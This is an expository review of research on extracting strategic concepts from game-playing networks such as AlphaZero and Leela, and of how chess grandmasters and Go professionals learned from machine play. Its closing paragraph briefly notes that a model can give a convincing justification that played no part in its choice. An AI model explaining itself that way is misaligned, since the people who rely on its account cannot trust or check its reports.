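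| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

The researchers searched layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23, which belongs to the policy output. They chose these layers partly because AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games in layer 19, or about 5%, and 227 more in layer 23. They also expected late layers to hold more complex concepts and to have more influence on the choice of move.

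AlphaZero's games could have a higher rank simply because their positions are more varied. The researchers reject this explanation because the rank of the raw input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games than for human ones. But the input rank can miss new combinations of pieces. Suppose that some human positions have a rook on h1 and others have a pawn on h5, but none has both, while AlphaZero's games include all three cases. The two pieces contribute two directions to the input in either sample. If an activation in some layer responds only to the combination, AlphaZero's games will have a third direction in that layer. An unusual arrangement of pieces can therefore raise the rank without reflecting a new idea, so the comparison is a reasonable guide to where to search for new concepts but weak evidence that they exist.

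### From a line of moves to a vector

Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points to find concepts it learned late. They found 3,974 positions from its games where the two versions' policies ranked different moves first.

They then ran AlphaZero's tree search on these positions, which produced a preferred line of moves and many inferior lines that the search rated lower or visited less often. AlphaZero may have chosen arbitrarily between lines that were about equally good, so they set minimum gaps of 0.20 in value and 10% in visits. The lines were five or ten moves long.

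The main assumption is that AlphaZero prefers a line because the line has more of some concept, such as active pieces. If so, there should be a direction in the activations that scores higher along the preferred line than along the inferior one. The researchers look for the sparsest such direction v by solving

minimise Σ|v_i|

such that v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t ≤ T,

where z_t⁺ holds a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, z_t⁻ holds those after t moves of the inferior line, and T is the length of the lines. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. If a concept matters only to the side whose plan it is, the constraints apply only to every second move.

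A single inferior line allows many possible answers, so the researchers added more inferior lines that branch off from the preferred line at later moves, each with its own inequalities. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on an answer that is only locally best.

In the printed form, setting every entry of v to zero meets all the constraints at no cost. A working version therefore needs a margin, for example that the preferred line must score at least 1 higher. With that margin, here is an invented example for a layer with only two activations:

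| Comparison | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| After move 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

The constraints are 2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1. Adding them gives 4v₁ ≥ 2, so v₁ is at least 0.5. The smallest vector that satisfies both is v = (0.5, 0). The first activation is higher on the preferred line both times, while the second is higher once and lower once, so the second gets a weight of zero.

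More comparisons can change the vector as well as confirm it. Suppose another inferior line gives a difference of (1, 3). The old vector scores only 0.5 on it, below the required minimum of 1. Adding the constraint v₁ + 3v₂ ≥ 1 changes the best solution to v = (4/7, 1/7), which gives the second activation a nonzero weight again.

A real layer has 16,384 activations, and each problem has few constraints. Five inequalities never need more than five nonzero entries in v, and with so many activations available, a solver will nearly always find a few that fit by chance. Finding a solution is therefore very little evidence that v represents a concept.

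A familiar confound is that a direction encoding only who is winning could satisfy the constraints in almost any problem, because AlphaZero chooses lines that lead to better positions. The risk is greatest when the constraints apply to every second move. AlphaZero's input always represents the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a direction for "the player to move is winning" changes sign after each move and would usually fail constraints that apply to every move.

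*unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a short LessWrong post, groups the study with other work that finds directions by contrasting pairs of activations, such as a method that found directions correlated with truth in a language model. The chess method differs in that its pairs come from the search, without anyone labelling positions.

### Teaching a weaker version of AlphaZero

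Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and take knowledge to be something that helps with a new task. Their first filter therefore tests whether a vector is useful for teaching.

For each vector, they search a set of positions for prototypes, in which the vector also separates AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept as, roughly, manoeuvres that span the whole board.

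The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, which already understands chess but should not yet know the concept. The researchers choose the latest checkpoint whose first choice of move agrees with the teacher's in less than 20% of the prototypes. They split the prototypes at random and train the student on one part by minimising

Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x)),

where KL measures how far apart the two networks' move probabilities are in position x. They then count how often the student picks the teacher's move on the remaining prototypes. Other students learn from random positions in AlphaZero's games, since any lesson from a much stronger player might help.

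In the published examples, the student is a checkpoint from 16,000 steps into training. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on new prototypes as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play, depending on the concept. Students trained on random positions improved much less.

The students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students taught with random positions. This weakens the evidence that they learned a particular concept. The prototypes may be better training examples in general, perhaps because their best moves are clearer or harder to find. A stricter control would train students on prototypes of a different concept. If the original concept's prototypes still worked better, the general quality of prototypes could not explain the difference.

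That comparison would also help with the value confound. If a direction encodes only who is winning, its prototypes would be a nearly random selection of positions, so studying them should help little more than studying random positions. The existing filter probably removes many such directions, but one could pass if its prototypes happened to be instructive.

This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. The published account links the figure to the 20% limit on the student's agreement with the teacher, so it is unclear how many failed because the teaching did not work.

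### Filtering out what human games already contain

The second filter asks whether a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Schut and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of activations down into perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the activity they account for. They do this separately for the human and the AlphaZero positions, take the first k directions from each, and see how closely a weighted sum of them can reproduce the vector v. The novelty score is

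min_β ‖v − Σ β_i u_i^h‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γ_i u_i^a‖²,

where u_i^h are the directions from human games, u_i^a are those from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the best-fitting weights. The score is positive if AlphaZero's directions leave a smaller error.

As an invented example, let v = (0.6, 0.8). If the main human direction is (1, 0), reconstructing v from it leaves a squared error of 0.64. If AlphaZero's main direction is (0, 1), the error is 0.36. The score is the difference, 0.28, so v counts as novel for k = 1. The researchers required AlphaZero's directions to leave a smaller error at every k they tried, because choosing a single k could favour one side.

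This filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teaching test. Out of every 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

The novelty score compares how prominent a direction is in two sets of games, so it doesn't measure whether people know the idea. A strategy that every grandmaster understands but seldom plays could count as novel. Press and Golubev mention AlphaZero's habit of advancing its rook's pawn to h6 against a castled king, which chess masters had already described by 2019. This habit might still look new if the sample consisted mostly of older human games. Grandmasters may also avoid a plan they know because it is too risky to calculate at the board.

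The filter can also make the opposite error and reject a new concept. If a concept is an unusual combination of directions that are all common in human games, those directions will reproduce its vector well and the filter may reject it, even though the researchers count new combinations of familiar ideas as part of M−H.

### Checks with concepts that people can name

A method for finding unknown concepts is hard to test because there is no known answer to check its results against. Schut and colleagues therefore tested the optimisation on concepts that already had labels, which let them take the constraints from positions where the concept was known to be present instead of from the search. They then checked the resulting vectors on positions they had not used to find them, and varied the number of examples they gave the method. They conclude that it finds high-quality vectors from little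 data.

The concept vectors in the Chess960 study have nearly the same form. Their accuracy gives the method some independent support, though some of that accuracy may come from detecting the chosen move.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether amplifying the vectors affects play. They added more of a concept to AlphaZero's activations as it solved puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, each of which illustrates a strategic idea. If a vector represents knight outposts, amplifying it should make AlphaZero better at the outpost puzzles in particular. Improvement on every kind of puzzle would suggest that the vector encodes something more general, such as confidence or aggression.

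Both checks are easier than the real task. Labelled examples specify the concept to look for, whereas the search only indicates that one line is better than another, possibly for several reasons at once. The checks show that the optimisation can recover a concept from good constraints, but they don't show that the search provides good constraints.

Amplification could be extended to the unnamed concepts with a test that would not require naming them. One could remove a discovered vector from AlphaZero's activations and check whether the network stops choosing its original move in that concept's prototypes but still chooses well in other concepts' prototypes.

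### What the method takes for granted

The method can only find concepts that correspond to a single direction in one layer. The probing studies found that many known concepts do, but unknown ones might not. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss nonlinear concepts, and that it looks for a single concept even though a plan can depend on several.

The method also relies on AlphaZero being right. AlphaZero's search determines which line counts as good, and the student is scored on agreeing with AlphaZero, not on winning. If AlphaZero had a consistent blind spot, as KataGo has with rings of stones, the method could extract the error as a teachable concept that is absent from human games. The researchers could guard against this by having the student play matches before and after training, or by checking the prototypes with an unrelated engine.

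The dependence on search also limits what the vectors can show about the network. The activations z_t⁺ come from running the network on positions that the search has already reached. A vector that separates these positions from worse ones may not be detectable in the starting position, so the method does not show that the network represents the plan before the search finds it. Showing that would require experiments like those on Leela's look-ahead.

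The method relies on human judgement, even though nobody labels the concepts. Schut and colleagues chose the layers, the thresholds and the two filters. They also report filtering some of the prototypes by hand, so a set of puzzles may look coherent partly because of how they selected it.

To help people interpret the discovered concepts, Schut and colleagues built a graph that connects the concepts' vectors to Stockfish concepts and strategic themes. One discovered concept was linked to White's space and to recapturing pieces, and the researchers suggest that its plans gain space and win back material a few moves later. These links are useful hints, but the graph relates unfamiliar concepts only to familiar ones. The researchers similarly argue that describing a new concept in words will make it sound like an old one. In the final test, four grandmasters tried to learn the concepts from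 the puzzles alone.

### Dictionaries of features

Later researchers have mostly used a different method, the sparse autoencoder. It tries to rebuild every list of activations x from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ Σ f_i d_i + b,

where each d_i is a direction, b is a constant list, and f_i says how strongly feature i is present. Training penalises the number or size of the f_i, so only a few features are active at a time. Schut's method solves a separate problem for each concept, whereas an autoencoder learns thousands of features at once and needs neither labels nor a search.

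*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained such autoencoders on language models that play chess and Othello. It used the activations after the sixth layer, where probes could already read many properties of the board. Researchers can therefore check the features against known board properties, but the test rewards an autoencoder for finding what people had already found.

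Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined the two approaches. He gave the autoencoder Leela's activations for a starting position together with those for a later position, from either the best line or a worse one. He divided the features into a group c, which should be the same for both lines, and a group d, which should differ. The additional training penalty was

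Σ|c⁺ − c⁻| + Σ|d⁺ · d⁻|,

where the plus and minus signs mark the good and the bad line. The first sum is smallest when the c features agree, and the second when each d feature is active for at most one of the lines.

The separation hardly worked. A probe that used the d features to tell good lines from bad ones reached an F1 score of 0.566, where F1 combines precision and recall and guessing on balanced data gives about 0.5. The c features, which should have contained no such information, reached 0.537. Poupart also showed features that seemed to respond to piece safety and to threats by rooks, but he had picked them by hand. These examples show that some features make sense to a chess player, but they don't show how many do or whether Leela uses them to plan.

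Monroe and colleagues handled the selection problem better. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on Maia-3, which is similar to an autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the layers compute instead of reconstructing their activations. They published the first 20 of its 8,192 features from each layer, and because the features are in arbitrary order, this is close to a random sample. Some features correspond to forks and pins, while others make no sense from the positions alone but become clear when one sees which squares activate them. Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary, and a network that imitates human players is unlikely to contain concepts that people lack.

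Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a Leela network that learned from self-play, and tested their interpretations more strictly. For each selected feature, they wrote a rule, such as "a pawn can capture the piece on this square", and compared the squares that fit the rule with the squares where the feature was active. Precision is the share of active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule that are active.

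| Interpretation of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The rules fit simple facts better than tactics. Recall for mate threats may be low because the network divides them into narrower types, each with its own feature, that chess players don't name separately. Three players, the strongest rated above 2100, also scored how consistent the features seemed, from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and individual neurons 2.05, so the transcoder features are much easier to interpret.

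Lin and colleagues argue that their approach can find features that match no predefined human concept. But both of their checks favour features that match familiar concepts, because someone has to write the rule or see what the examples have in common. Features that fail these checks might represent something new about chess, but they might also be errors in the transcoder's imitation of the network, or parts of an idea that is spread over several features. The filters of Schut and colleagues could help sort them. Training a weaker network on positions from an erroneous feature should improve it little, so a researcher could train one on positions where an unexplained feature is active and see whether it improves more than it does with positions from other features.

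Press and Golubev have language models write each concept as a short computer program that anyone can read and run on a new position. Their method, BinProp, produced 192 concepts with eight models. Most concern familiar ideas such as extra material or the bishop pair, but a few are odd. One counts material only on the central squares from c3 to f6. Another compares the share of each player's legal moves that risk losing the moved piece.

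The best model's concepts scored an average of only 29.6% on new positions, compared with 3.1% when the model was asked directly for an explanation. Each score is the lowest of three accuracies, measured on good positions, bad positions and near misses. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, though the margin of error includes an even split. The programs describe differences between good and bad positions, and Press and Golubev do not claim that any engine computes them.

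## What grandmasters and Go players learned from machine strategies

After showing that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from their puzzles, Schut and colleagues gave such puzzles to four chess grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. The results below come from the *PNAS* version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

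### Puzzles before and after AlphaZero's answers

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the first or last round at random, and never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each player had different concepts, 13 in all. According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the players worked at home, with two hours for the first round, one for studying the answers and two for the last round.

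A puzzle counted as solved if the player found AlphaZero's continuation. According to the preprint, a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's answers | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

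The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. A player can only gain or lose whole puzzles, and the least spread-out set of changes that fits the published totals (five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three results of no change and two losses of one) has a standard error of 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of seven. It is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

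### A queen retreat and a pawn on h6

In the position where AlphaZero retreats its queen with Qc1, most chess players would continue attacking Black's king by capturing with the rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead regroups on the queenside, away from the king.

Chess players learn to keep attacking while they have more pieces than the defender near the enemy king, because any pause gives the defender time to bring help. Qc1 withdraws White's strongest attacking piece, the queen, from the attack, but a direct attack presumably fails, since AlphaZero finds no other way to keep White's advantage.

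Human players have a related idea, the principle of two weaknesses. If the defender can hold one weak point, the attacker opens a second front far away, because the defending pieces can't cover both. Players mostly use it in endgames, where slow manoeuvres are less risky. Qc1 looks like a similar idea in a position where most experts would not consider it.

In another puzzle, one of the grandmasters developed a bishop to e3, a normal move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, waits for Black to chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The resulting position is the same as the grandmaster's except for the pawn on h6. A few turns later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six on the beginner's scale. White stands better after this trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but would be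 lost if the pawn had not moved.

Provoking a weakness is a standard idea in chess. Players also know queen sacrifices, but usually as a way to win immediately. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice brings no immediate win, and White just keeps developing pieces.

A third puzzle belongs to the same concept as the bishop move. AlphaZero prepares to sacrifice a pawn on b4, in front of its own king on b1, to gain space and open the position. The grandmaster called the preparatory queen move "useful" but the pawn advance "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

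The grandmasters also called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These remarks show that the plans made sense to the players and surprised them. But the players may have appreciated a solution without being able to find the next one, and only the last round of puzzles tests whether they could.

### Learning the concepts or learning what to expect

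Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so the gains may have causes other than learning the concepts. By the last round, the players had more practice and knew more about the kind of answer AlphaZero tends to give. After seeing several quiet, unnatural solutions, a player could simply start to distrust the obvious move.

A player could improve just by rejecting the most natural move, without understanding any concept. Suppose, hypothetically, that a player narrows every puzzle down to three moves, one of which is AlphaZero's choice, and that the most natural of the three is right 25% of the time. A player who always chooses that move scores 25%, while one who rejects it and picks randomly between the other two scores 37.5%. That 12.5-point increase is more than half of the observed gain. Marking correct moves with bad reasoning as wrong would reduce this effect, but someone would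 have to judge the reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge that the answers may have prompted players to look for complex, counterintuitive ideas in general. They think top players are less likely to be affected because they look for such ideas anyway. They also mention overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty. With four puzzles per concept, one unusually easy puzzle changes a score by 25 percentage points. They call the work a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

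A crossover design would separate the explanations without needing more grandmasters. Each player would be tested on two concepts, study AlphaZero's answers for only one of them, and then be tested again on both. Practice and a general willingness to play unusual moves should help equally with both concepts, so any extra gain on the studied concept would come from studying the answers to its puzzles.

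As with the student network, the scoring measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a player who found an equally good alternative would get no credit. Using an unrelated engine to measure how much worse each answer was than the best move would solve this problem and also show whether the players' mistakes became smaller.

Whether the concepts are new depends on what counts as a concept. Schut and colleagues say that players know the individual elements from other contexts, but that combining them in these positions is surprising. They suspect that people learn which ideas belong to which kinds of position, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. The examples support this modest reading, since the grandmasters knew the idea of provoking a weakness but did not judge it worth doing in these positions.

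Such a set of judgements is one concept only if the positions have something in common. The researchers concede that the link between the bishop and pawn examples is not immediately clear. One could ask players who had studied the answers to sort new puzzles into groups. If their groups matched the concept vectors, the players would have learned what the positions share, even if nobody could put it into words.

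### Strategies that observers noticed in the games

People had found new ideas in machine play before anyone examined activations. The best-known case is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Professionals usually play their early moves on the third and fourth lines, and they thought a fifth-line move like this one gave the opponent too much territory along the side.

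*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. The move stands out because AlphaGo also rated it the best move. The low probability alone would not be remarkable, since about 325 points on the board were empty and a professional would almost never play on most of them, usually for good reason.

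This combination suggests an automatic way to look for strategies outside expert knowledge. In chess, one could use a network such as Maia-3, at its highest rating setting, to estimate how likely a person is to play each move, and a strong engine to estimate how good the move is. Strong but improbable moves would include new ideas, but also many deep tactics that any grandmaster would understand on seeing the solution, so someone would still have to look for ideas that recur.

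In *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's chess games for recurring ideas and drew attention to how it advances the rook's pawns on the edges of the board. AlphaZero often pushes its h-pawn to h6, next to the opponent's castled king. There the pawn takes squares away from the king and can support a mating attack much later. Beginners learn to develop their pieces and fight for the centre first, and to avoid flank pawn moves that achieve nothing immediate.

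Sadler and Regan's method gives players a plan they can use straight away, with a description, reasons and model games. Schut and colleagues object that people who study games this way still see the machine through human ideas. An advancing pawn is easy to notice and name, but it is much harder to recognise a single strategy that leads to a bishop move in one game and a queen move in another.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

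Go provides evidence about learning on a much larger scale than four grandmasters. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to score each one with a Decision Quality Index,

DQI = 100 − (W_AI − W_human),

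where W_AI is the chance of winning, in percent, after KataGo's preferred move and W_human is the chance after the move the professional played. If KataGo's move gives 54% and the professional's 51%, the score is 97. Unlike the scoring in the grandmaster experiment, this gives a good alternative nearly full marks.

The Novelty Index measures how early a game departs from all previous games in the database. It is 60 minus the number of the first move that creates a new sequence, so a game that does this at move 10 scores 50.

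Decision quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and strong programs became available to players. Novelty had been falling for decades, because a growing archive leaves fewer sequences unplayed, but it also jumped. To connect the two, Shin and colleagues fitted the model

DQI = 0.598·A − 0.608·N + 0.515·A·N + controls,

where A is 1 for moves made after the arrival of superhuman AI, N is 1 for the first new move of a game, and the controls account for the player and the move number. The coefficients imply these average scores, relative to other moves in the earlier period:

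| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.608 | +0.505 | +1.113 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.598 | +0.598 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves, but they improved almost twice as much and are now only about 0.09 points worse. With one new move among the first 60, new moves directly account for only about 3% of the overall improvement (1.113 / (1.113 + 59 × 0.598)). Novelty could matter more indirectly, because every later move in the game is also played in an unfamiliar position.

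Memorising the programs' moves is unlikely to explain all of the professionals' improvement. Shin and colleagues repeated the analysis on the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and decision quality still rose. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game has already left known sequences, and for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line. The results are consistent with players having absorbed general preferences from the programs, but the study used KataGo to evaluate the moves, and it is also one of the programs whose style the players may have absorbed. KataGo's blind spot for ringed groups should matter little so early in the game.

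Timing alone cannot show that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, summarises better evidence from an earlier natural experiment in Go. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The study also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that younger Go players improved considerably more than older ones.

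Access to a program may matter because players can learn more from it than from a list of its moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go players, suggests that people's decisions improve when they can observe an AI's reasoning process. A professional with an open-source program can try a different move and see how the program would punish it. The chess grandmasters saw AlphaZero's preferred lines but could not test alternatives in this way, and Schut and colleagues propose adding that option.

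### Lasting change or a brief disturbance

Other records make the change in Go look smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the distribution of the first two moves in each period with that in the previous period. The divergence spiked in 2018 and then returned to its level before AlphaGo. A map of the first 50 moves showed some expansion of existing groups of openings but no new groups. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites this as a warning against inferring lasting change from short-term novelty.

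The divergence compares neighbouring years, so a permanent change in openings produces a single spike and then a return to normal. The return therefore does not mean that professionals went back to their old openings. The lack of new groups is stronger evidence that the change was modest. It is also compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues, because a game can start with two familiar moves and become unique by move 8.

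*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* reports another kind of change, using a measure of the whole board. It treats groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. To measure the links between them, the researchers place a stone at random, use KataGo to estimate who is then likely to own each part of the board, and see which parts change together. They call the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links "strategic tension". It is high when a single move can affect many unsettled areas at once.

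Tension in professional Go games was roughly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high. Professionals now leave more of the board unresolved, which makes their play more like that of engines such as Leela Zero. The rise began around the time the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search appeared, but those programs were still far weaker than professionals, so something else probably started the change.

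Beginners produce even more tension than experts because they fight at close quarters, and random moves also produce more, so high tension alone does not indicate expertise. The researchers could tell these cases apart only by also measuring the average distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones. A statistic from game records can show that play has changed even if no one has named the new strategy, but very different causes can produce the same value.

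### What activations add to game records

Game records show which ideas machines use, whether those ideas win, and how far people adopt them. They also cover centuries of human play and programs whose networks are not public. Activations are available only for networks that researchers can run, but researchers can search the activations for a common factor behind moves that look unrelated, alter them to test whether that factor affects the choice of move, and find it in positions that never occurred in a game.

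The grandmaster experiment used little of this potential. The players saw positions and moves, as they would in any puzzle book, and the activations only determined which puzzles were grouped together, so it is unclear whether the concept vectors helped. To test this, a comparison group could study equally difficult positions chosen from AlphaZero's games without using activations, such as those where AlphaZero played a strong move that a human would be unlikely to play. If that group improved as much on new puzzles, the game records would have been enough.

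No later study appears to have made this comparison. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, cites recent work by Ma and colleagues in which models justify their actions in English. Such explanations would make machine strategies easier to study than unlabelled puzzles do. But a model can give a convincing reason that played no part in its choice, and checking the reason would again require tests on the activations.
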